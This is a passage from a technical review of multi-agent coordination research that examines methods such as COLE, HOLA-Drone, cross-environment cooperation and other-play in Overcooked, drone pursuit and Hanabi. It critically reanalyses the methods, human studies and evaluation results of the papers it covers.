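### The evidence that COLE overcame incompatibility

Li and colleagues drew the same heat maps for COLE as for MEP, using 50 policies from evenly spaced points in training. This time, the dark cells, which mark preferred partners, clustered around the diagonal. The researchers concluded that most policies did best with the newest policy at each stage, and that COLE therefore "effectively overcomes" cooperative incompatibility.

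COLE does not meet the paper's own definition of the ideal, because being the best partner for most of the other strategies is not enough. Its pattern of results is closer to the ideal than MEP's, but the definition does not include partial success.

The pattern may also reflect ordinary gains in skill. Each COLE agent starts as a copy of the previous one and trains with earlier versions, so it should become a better partner for them as it improves. Plain self-play, in which one agent keeps improving without changing its habits, might produce a similar diagonal, but Li and colleagues show no self-play map for comparison.

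Even a perfect diagonal would not rule out failures with partners from outside the training process, such as a tomato cook.

### The study with 130 people

For the journal version, Li and colleagues recruited 148 students and excluded 18 for problems such as incomplete questionnaires. Of the remaining 130, 70 had never played the commercial Overcooked game and only 7 considered themselves experts. After a practice game with a model of human play, each person played ten one-minute games, one with each of two agents in each of the five kitchens. One agent was always COLE, and the other came from one of the four rival methods, chosen at random. People could tell the agents apart only by the colour of their hats. The kitchens came in a fixed order, but the order of the two agents within each kitchen was random.

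Each person played with both COLE and a rival, so differences in skill between people have little effect on the comparison. However, only about 32 people played with each rival.

At the end, participants answered three questions on a seven-point scale: which agent cooperated more fluently, which they preferred playing with, and which they understood better. In the table, 1 means the strongest preference for COLE and 0.5 means no preference:

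| COLE compared with | Fluency | Preference | Understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.80 |
| PBT | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| FCP | 0.78 | 0.85 | 0.78 |
| MEP | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

COLE came out ahead in every comparison, most clearly against self-play. Li and colleagues interpret scores above 0.8 as a probability of over 80 per cent that COLE will do better, but the scores are not the percentages of people who chose COLE. If they converted the seven-point scale linearly to a range of 0 to 1, a score of 0.60 corresponds to 4.6 on the original scale, where 4 means no preference. They report no margins of error, so the small preference over MEP may not be reliable.

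People also rated each agent after every game on teamwork, contribution and how well they understood its intentions. COLE had the highest ratings and game scores in Asymmetric Advantages, Forced Coordination and Counter Circuit. In Cramped Room, every agent except the self-play agent did about equally well.

In Coordination Ring, MEP did slightly better than COLE. The recordings showed that the MEP agent always walked anticlockwise, so people quickly adapted to it. COLE varied its route according to the situation, which could lead to more conflicts.

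Li and colleagues say that MEP's predictability led people to misjudge its contribution and teamwork. However, people also earned more points with MEP than with COLE in this kitchen, so their ratings seem reasonable. A predictable agent relies on its partner to adapt, which works if the partner is a person who can. The human proxy can't adapt, and COLE had scored higher than MEP when paired with it in the same kitchen. This fits Carroll and colleagues' suspicion that rigid agents do worse with the proxy than they would with people.

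### Why larger teams need more than pairwise scores

All these results are for two players, and Li and colleagues acknowledged that the original framework covered only two-player games. With three or more players, the scores of pairs may give no information about the score of a team. Suppose a room has three exits, each policy always guards one particular exit, and a team catches an intruder only if it guards all three. Any pair of policies scores 0, so the payoff matrix contains only zeros and can't be used to distinguish a team that covers every exit from one in which two members guard the same exit.

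The number of combinations also grows. Fifty policies make 19,600 different teams of three, 16 times the number of pairs.

In *HOLA-Drone*, Li and colleagues replaced the game graph with a hypergraph, whose edges, called hyperedges, can each join more than two nodes. Each hyperedge joins the members of a possible team, and its weight is the team's average score. The preference hypergraph keeps only the hyperedge for each policy's best team, directed from that policy to its teammates.

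The centrality scale runs in the opposite direction from COLE's. If $d(i)$ policies point to policy $i$ in a population of $n$, its centrality is

$$\eta_i = \frac{d(i)}{n-1}.$$

A value of 1 means that every other policy has $i$ in its best team, and 0 means that none does. For teams of two, the value is one minus the COLE value.

Here is an invented example with four policies and teams of three:

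| Team | Score |
|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 90 |
| 2, 3, 4 | 60 |
| 1, 3, 4 | 50 |
| 1, 2, 4 | 40 |

Policies 1, 2 and 3 do best together, and policy 4 does best with 2 and 3. Policies 2 and 3 therefore both have a centrality of 1, policy 1 has 0.67 and policy 4 has 0.

In a population of four, only one policy could have perfect centrality when teams had two members. Here, with teams of three, two policies do, because each policy points to two teammates instead of one. This also raises the average centrality from 0.33 to 0.67, so values for different team sizes are not comparable.

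A new problem is that a policy shares the credit for its teammates' work. If policies 1 and 2 earned the 90 points while policy 3 did nothing, policy 3 would still receive an edge from both.

#### Preparing for the hardest teammates

In *HOLA-Drone*, a single agent learns to work with two others that it does not control. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *AT-Drone*, extended the method to several learning agents at once. Their version, HOLA-Drone V2, uses a max-min objective: it looks for the groups of teammates with which the learners do worst and trains the learners to do better with those groups. In its simplest form, the objective is

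$$\max_{L}\ \min_{C}\ w(L \cup C),$$

where $L$ is the set of learners' policies, $C$ is a group of teammates and $w$ is the score of the whole team. Suppose that one set of learners scores 80, 70 and 20 with three groups of teammates, and another scores 60, 55 and 50. The first has the higher average, at 56.7 compared with 55, but the max-min objective selects the second.

The method thus protects performance with a minority of teammates, which optimizing the average score can sacrifice. However, if every set of learners scores 0 with one group of teammates, the worst score is always 0 and cannot be used to distinguish good learners from bad ones.

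*AT-Drone* is mainly a benchmark for teams of drones that chase moving targets, called evaders. Its four arenas have four pursuers each. The easiest has two evaders and three obstacles. An arena with one obstacle is slightly harder because the evaders have more room to escape. The hardest has three evaders and five obstacles. The benchmark includes seven training methods and three collections of unfamiliar teammates. One of the methods, NAHT-D, differs from HOLA-Drone V2 by training a network to infer how teammates behave from their recent actions.

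### Results with drones and walking robots

The *HOLA-Drone* experiments used three pursuers and two evaders in an arena of 3.6 by 5 metres with five obstacles. The evaders flew twice as fast as the pursuers, which had 100 seconds to get within 20 centimetres of each evader. One pursuer was the trained agent. The other two used policies from a pool of four that were unfamiliar to the agent, ranging from a simple program that chases evaders independently to one modelled on group hunting. When tested separately on catching one evader, these policies had success rates between 62 and 98 per cent.

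Li and colleagues compared HOLA-Drone with the same four methods as in the Overcooked tests, but not with COLE. The trained agent's team caught both evaders in 82 per cent of games, compared with 72 per cent for fictitious co-play, the next best method. The team crashed in 13.67 per cent of games, compared with at least 22.67 per cent for the other methods. Its games averaged 664 steps, while the averages for the other methods were at least 801.

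These are averages over three training runs with 50 games each. Even if the training runs did not differ, chance would give the 10-point lead over fictitious co-play a standard error of nearly 5 points. The average also does not show whether the method fails with particular pairs of teammates. The pool contains six possible pairs of different teammates, and a method that succeeded in 98 per cent of games with five pairs and never with the sixth would also average about 82 per cent.

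In a second test, both teammates were self-play agents from the same training method. HOLA-Drone's success rate was about 10 per cent higher than that of MEP, the next best method, and its games lasted 612 steps on average, against 765 for MEP.

#### The sampling rule

Like COLE, HOLA-Drone trains more with policies that contribute little to cooperation. It measures a policy's contribution with the Myerson value, a version of the Shapley value for members connected in a graph. When the inverse of each policy's mean score replaced this measure, the success rate fell and collisions increased.

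Li, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Robot Open Adaptive Teaming Across Unseen Environments, Partners, and Scales*, present this result as proof that modelling relationships within whole teams is essential, but their formulas suggest otherwise. They define the value of a group of policies as the total score of all teams that its members can form. When policies join the group in random order, a team's score is added when its last member joins. Each of a team's three members is last equally often, so each receives a third of the score on average.

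A policy's Myerson value is then one third of the total score of its teams. If the hypergraph contains every possible team of three, this value is proportional to the policy's mean score, and the full and reduced versions would sample partners identically. The difference in their results must therefore have a cause such as teams missing from the hypergraph, a different formula in the program, or chance. Both versions use the scores of whole teams, so testing whether those scores matter would require a comparison with scores for pairs.

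#### Teams that change during a game

The 2026 study drops "Drone" from the method's name and extends the method to teams whose members join or leave during a game. A policy's centrality is now averaged over all permitted team sizes. In the example with four policies, policy 2 has a centrality of 1 in teams of three. If only one policy pointed to it in teams of two, its centrality there would be 0.33 and its average would be 0.67.

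The results for HOLA in fixed teams are identical to those from 2024, including the 82 per cent success rate and the 13.67 per cent collision rate, so they are not a second confirmation. A new test placed fixed teams in arenas with unfamiliar obstacles. HOLA succeeded in 44.00 per cent of games there and PBT in 42.67 per cent, a difference of two games out of 150 per method. Both methods had collisions in 54.67 per cent of games, so collisions were the main reason for failure.

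With changing teams, the differences were larger. HOLA's drones had a capture rate of about 73 per cent in familiar arenas and 85 per cent in unfamiliar ones. Self-play reached 60 and 73 per cent, and PBT stayed below 40 per cent in both. The unfamiliar arenas were probably easier because they had three obstacles instead of one, which Li and colleagues believe helped the pursuers corner the evaders. So the higher score there is not evidence that HOLA adapts especially well to new surroundings.

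In simulations of four-legged robots, HOLA had capture rates of 57.2 per cent in familiar arenas and 62.6 per cent in unfamiliar ones. The closest rival was MAPPO, a standard method for training a whole team together, which was between 6 and 10 points behind. MAPPO had a slightly lower collision rate in unfamiliar arenas, 31.8 per cent compared with HOLA's 33.0. In the fixed-team test with drones, though, MAPPO had succeeded in no more than 40 per cent of games, far behind fictitious co-play. Li and colleagues do not discuss how fictitious co-play or MEP performed with changing teams, so it is unclear whether HOLA would still lead them there.

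Li and colleagues also ran the trained policies on real drones and four-legged robots without further training. This shows that the policies can control physical machines, but the researchers report no separate success rates for these runs.

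## Whether partner diversity is the right remedy

Population methods are based on the assumption that an agent fails with new partners because it trained with too few kinds of partner. There is good evidence for this. Teiletche and colleagues' agents scored about zero with at least one test partner when they had trained with only one or two kinds of script. *ZSC-Eval* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) found an even clearer effect in a simulated football drill. On a scale where 1 is the best achievable score with the same teammates, self-play scored 0.20, while five methods that train with a varied pool of partners scored 0.75 to 0.81.

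The confidence intervals of those five methods all overlap, so varying the partners mattered far more than how they were made. However, a sixth method, E3T, reached 0.66 without any pool. E3T is a form of self-play that makes the partner act partly at random and trains a network to predict the partner's actions. It achieved at least three quarters of the gain, so it is unclear what the pool itself contributes.

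### Choosing the test partners

Part of the difficulty is measurement. If the test partners resemble the training partners, a high score says little about anyone else. ZSC-Eval is a toolkit that produces separate test partners in four steps:

1. As in hidden-utility self-play, one player trains on the game score plus random bonuses for certain events, and a second player trains as an approximate best response to the first.
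2. It repeats this many times. Limits on the size and number of the bonuses rule out very strange partners, and the game score gives each partner a reason not to sabotage the game.
3. It counts how often each event happens in the games of each best response, then selects the partners whose best responses differ most.
4. It adds earlier versions of the selected partners, which reach about half the score.

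Step 3 compares the best responses because two partners can behave differently and still need the same kind of help. If $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are the lists of event counts for two best responses, the measure of their diversity is

$$|\theta_1|^2|\theta_2|^2 - (\theta_1\cdot\theta_2)^2.$$

This is zero if both do the same things in the same proportions. (As printed, the measure also quadruples if one of them does everything twice as often, so it favours partners whose best response is busy.)

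The toolkit then divides the agent's score with each partner by the score of that partner's best response. Policy O, the onion specialist, would get 0.1 with a tomato cook. This division gives a weak partner as much influence as a strong one, which a plain average of scores would not.

The final step, though, is a poor choice for finding cooperative incompatibility. Wang and colleagues average only the middle half of the results, for statistical reliability, so an agent that matches the best response with 80 per cent of its partners and scores nothing with the rest would get a perfect 1. They also recommend reporting the range of the middle half, which would miss the same failure.

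The choice of test partners changed the ranking of methods considerably. Here are the rankings in two kitchens, from best to worst, where HSP is hidden-utility self-play and FCP is fictitious co-play:

| Test partners | Coordination Ring | Counter Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| People | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play | HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, self-play |
| ZSC-Eval partners | MEP, HSP, FCP, COLE, self-play | HSP, FCP, MEP, COLE, self-play |
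| Human proxy | MEP, HSP, FCP, COLE, self-play | MEP, FCP, HSP, COLE, self-play |
| Self-play agents | MEP, COLE, FCP, HSP, self-play | COLE, FCP, MEP, HSP, self-play |

In Counter Circuit, COLE ranked first with self-play agents but fourth with people. Li and colleagues' own study with people had ranked COLE first in that kitchen. Three people worked on both ZSC-Eval and the journal version of COLE, so unfamiliarity with the method is unlikely to explain the difference.

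The evidence that ZSC-Eval predicts results with people is thin. Self-play came last every time, so only the other four methods varied in rank. In Coordination Ring, one in six random orderings of those four would match the human ranking at least as well as ZSC-Eval did. The human proxy gave the same order as ZSC-Eval there, so ZSC-Eval did better than the proxy only in Counter Circuit. ZSC-Eval's test partners also resemble the training partners of hidden-utility self-play, which may favour that method.

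Self-play still did worse than every population method in both kitchens. But larger populations helped less than the case for partner diversity would suggest. Wang and colleagues trained with pools of 12, 24 and 36 partners (25, 50 and 75 for COLE) and saw a clear benefit from size only in kitchens with several recipes. In Forced Coordination and Asymmetric Advantages, the methods hardly differed.

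All the methods achieved a smaller fraction of the best response's score with the more skilled half of the test partners, and larger pools helped less with those partners. Wang and colleagues suspect that the pools contain too few different experts. If so, the premise that diverse partners help still holds, but existing methods supply the wrong kind of diversity. A smaller fraction doesn't necessarily mean fewer soups, however, because the best response to a skilled partner scores more than the best response to a less skilled one.

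### Practice in unfamiliar positions

Gessler and colleagues' experiment with varied starting positions challenges the premise more directly. Self-play from these positions raised cross-play scores considerably in three kitchens, even though each policy trained only with itself. Gessler and colleagues conclude that the original Overcooked is unsuitable for testing zero-shot coordination. A population method that does well there may succeed because of the unusual positions its partners create rather than the conventions they follow.

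The starting positions came from games between different policies, so the experiment still needed a population and left out only the practice with its members. It also didn't include a population method with the same amount of training. The results therefore suggest why varied partners help in Overcooked, but they don't suggest that another method would work better.

To test coordination itself, Gessler and colleagues built OvercookedV2. Players see only the area around them, the required recipe changes, and not everyone can see the sign that displays it. There are three kinds of layout, each in a simple and a more complex version:

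- In *Grounded Coordination*, one player sees the recipe and the other cooks. The first can press a button that reveals the recipe, at a cost in points.
- In *Test-Time Protocol Formation*, there is no such button. The players find out only whether a delivery was correct, and have to develop a code during the game.
- In *Demo Cook*, there is neither a button nor feedback. The informed player can show what to cook by putting the right ingredient into the pot.

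The table shows average cross-play scores for ten training runs of each method:

| Layout | Self-play | Varied starting positions | Other-play | Fictitious co-play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Coordination, simple | −55 | −17 | 4 | 46 |
| Grounded Coordination, ring | −12 | −16 | −9 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, simple | −81 | −55 | −3 | 6 |
| Test-Time Protocol, wide | −30 | −12 | −11 | 23 |
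| Demo Cook, simple | 36 | 112 | 47 | 1 |
| Demo Cook, wide | 40 | 60 | 62 | 13 |

Varied starting positions helped a lot in the simple Demo Cook layout, but the average score stayed below zero in the first four layouts. There, self-play pairs scored between 145 and 194 with their own partners, often by placing an ingredient on a counter as a signal. With a stranger, they stalled or kept delivering the wrong soup. Training from more starting positions does not resolve these failures, because they are real clashes of convention.

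Fictitious co-play was best in the same four layouts and worst in the other two. Even its best result, 46, has a standard deviation of 47, and a score just above zero may only mean that the agents delivered little. The test also didn't quite match the training, because each agent had trained with self-play policies but was tested with other fictitious co-play agents. Gessler and colleagues add that their population was small and a larger one might help.

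### Many kitchens, one partner

Jha, Carvalho and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination*, drop the population altogether. Their method, CEC, trains one policy in self-play but changes the environment from game to game. If $w_m(s,s)$ is the self-play score in environment $m$, it maximises the average over environments,

$$\mathbb{E}_{m}\,[w_m(s,s)].$$

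The first test of cross-environment cooperation (CEC) was a game in which two players start on opposite sides of an open grid and must step onto different goal squares. Separately trained self-play agents often choose the same square. Fictitious co-play did better, but failed when the squares moved. CEC trained with random positions and scored 0.931 in an arrangement it had never seen, where an agent that responded perfectly to either choice by its partner would have scored 0.955.

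For Overcooked, the program takes the walls of one of the five standard kitchens, places pots, onions, plates and delivery points at random, and rotates the result. This can produce about $10^{17}$ kitchens. Jha and colleagues excluded the five original kitchens from CEC's training and trained every method for 3 billion game steps. CEC still had higher average cross-play scores in those five than self-play, fictitious co-play and E3T, which had all trained in them. In 100 other new kitchens, fictitious co-play and E3T scored zero.

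One reason may be that an agent can't find the onions by always going to the third square from the left if they keep moving. Varied kitchens also put the players into many different positions relative to each other, so part of the gain may have the same cause as in Gessler and colleagues' experiment. But some conventions work in every kitchen. A cook who always walks clockwise can still do so when the kitchen is rotated, and only mirroring the kitchen would reverse the direction.

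The CEC agents could therefore score well in cross-play because they all share a habit. Jha and colleagues checked for this by pairing agents from different methods. They then treated the choice of method as a game in which methods that score well become more common. The population moved towards CEC or a version of it with extra training in one kitchen. The extra training raised cross-play scores in that kitchen but made the agent worse in new ones.

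Eighty people also played with the agents, half in Counter Circuit and half in Coordination Ring. They scored higher with CEC than with fictitious co-play, but lower than with E3T. Yet they rated CEC above all the other methods across seven questions, including how well it adapted and how frustrating it was, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues think adapting to people lowers the score when those people play badly, whereas E3T focuses on the score. Which agent is the better partner therefore depends on what the person wants from the game.

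The main limit of this comparison is that it included only one population method, fictitious co-play. E3T, like CEC, does not use a population. The training runs in fictitious co-play can settle on the same convention, so CEC outperformed one of the least varied kinds of population.

### Varying both

The later study *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination* found a case where varied environments are not enough. Its foraging game has two goals, and two players earn a reward only if they both go to the same goal and stay there. CEC agents coped with new goal positions, but their scores fell when they played with agents from other runs. As in the corridor, both partners had to make the same choice, and separate runs had learned different ways of choosing. CEC agents also differed in Overcooked's Counter Circuit layout, where some tended to move left when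 they held an onion just below a pot, and others tended to turn to the pot.

The study's own method, CECP, uses these differences. It trains six CEC agents, saves copies of each early, midway and late in training, and then trains a new agent with these copies as partners in many environments. The new agent has memory and must predict the next state of the game, which requires some idea of what its partner will do. In the foraging game, CEC earned about half as much as CECP when both the goal positions and the partner were new.

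CECP also had the highest cross-play scores in the five original kitchens, although it had not trained in them, and outperformed CEC in 100 other new kitchens. In the two kitchens that Jha and colleagues had used, 73 people scored higher with CECP than with CEC, fictitious co-play, MEP, CoMeDi or PACE, which rewards an agent for identifying its partner. The participants also found CECP more adaptable, less frustrating and less likely to get in the way.

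This test did not include E3T, the one method with which people had scored higher than with CEC in the earlier study, so it is unclear whether CECP would beat it. Training CECP also took about seven times as many game steps as training one CEC agent, because each of the six partners needed 3 billion steps of its own. CECP differs from CEC in both its partners and its prediction task, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the partners. Without the prediction task, CECP's cross-play scores clearly fell. Jha and colleagues had tried to combine varied partners and environments with standard networks and got poor results.

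The agent seems to have learned mostly how skilled its partners are. A simple classifier could tell from the agent's internal state whether the partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy improved as the game went on. In one position in Coordination Ring, the agent put its onion into the nearest pot if the partner was well trained, expecting help with filling it, but preferred to complete the soup in the other pot if the partner was poorly trained. The researchers acknowledge that this internal state reflects broad skill and not a partner's particular intentions. These results are therefore weaker evidence that CECP recognises conventions.

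The study claims to be the first to combine the two kinds of variety successfully. But *Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2025) had already selected kitchens and partners in pairs, favouring pairs with which the agent scored poorly, and reported better cross-play results than rival methods in all five test layouts. Two rival methods that selected by regret did worse than random selection.

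### Other-play

Training with a varied population can teach an agent the wrong strategy when its eventual partner is also designed to work with strangers. In the lever game, self-play agents always pull one of the nine levers that pay 1. Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination*, point out that the best response to a population of such agents is to pick one of the nine at random. Two agents trained this way would usually pick different levers, although both could have pulled the one that pays 0.9. Adding more self-play agents to the population would not help, because none of them ever pulls the 0.9 lever.

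Hu and colleagues' other-play avoids this without a partner population. The agent plays with a copy of itself whose view of the game the program has relabelled at random. If $\phi$ is a relabelling that leaves the rules and rewards unchanged, other-play maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\phi}\,[w(s,\phi(s))].$$

Under random relabelling, a policy that always pulls lever 3 meets a copy that is equally likely to pull any of the nine interchangeable levers, so it scores 0.11 on average. Relabelling never swaps the odd lever with another, so a policy that always pulls it scores 0.9.

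Shuffling the names of the colours in Hanabi raised the average cross-play score from 2.52 to 15.32 for the basic method and from 17.65 to 22.07 for the variant that also predicts playable cards. Self-play scores hardly changed. Hu and colleagues had also tried training a population of agents, but this did not produce high cross-play scores.

Twenty members of a board game club each played one game with an other-play agent and one with an existing self-play agent. They averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. The self-play agent had scored 20.99 in cross-play with agents that differed from it only in the random seed, so that score was a poor guide to how well it would play with people.

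Other-play removes only conventions that break when things are relabelled. One Hanabi agent learned to use a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card", which works however the colours are named. The designer must also know the symmetries, and in Overcooked these depend on the layout. Gessler and colleagues shuffled the ingredients and got better cross-play than with self-play in all six layouts, but the average never rose above 62.

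Treutlein and colleagues found a more basic problem. Suppose two players each pull one of two levers in each of two rounds. They gain 1 point if they match and lose 1 if they don't, and they see each other's first choice before the second round. With no way to tell the levers apart, they choose at random in the first round. If they match, they can both repeat their choice or both switch. When both players follow the same rule, they earn 0.5 points on average, the most that other-play allows. But a player who repeats and a player who switches always choose different levers after a match, so they average −0.5. Other-play learned both rules equally often.

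Both players could agree on a way to break such ties. Treutlein and colleagues gave every agent the same randomly initialised network to rank the candidate policies, which raised cross-play scores close to the best possible. They prove that this approach is optimal under Hu and colleagues' assumptions, but reject it as a solution because sharing an arbitrary network is itself a convention agreed in advance.

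One proposal would let designers share the general idea of an algorithm but not its code, settings or random seeds. *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?* (2026) describes a similar test that pairs agents from different implementations of one algorithm. Each implementation must first do well enough in self-play, so that a low score when paired with the others is less likely to come from a bad implementation.

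### Language models in Hanabi

Agents built on language models can start with habits learned from similar training text, even if they have never practised together. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) tested this in Hanabi with two models that had to keep track of their own deductions. In single-model teams, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini 11.3. Teams of one Grok 3 Mini and one to four copies of o4-mini generally scored between these values. By contrast, the scores of Hu and colleagues' basic agents collapsed when they were paired with unfamiliar partners.

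The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and it covers only one pair of fairly old models. The models also scored far less with their own copies than the trained agents did, so they may have had few private codes that would fail with a different partner. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 gave opposite meanings to the same light in Hayler and colleagues' Cat & Dog game, where the choice of signal was arbitrary.
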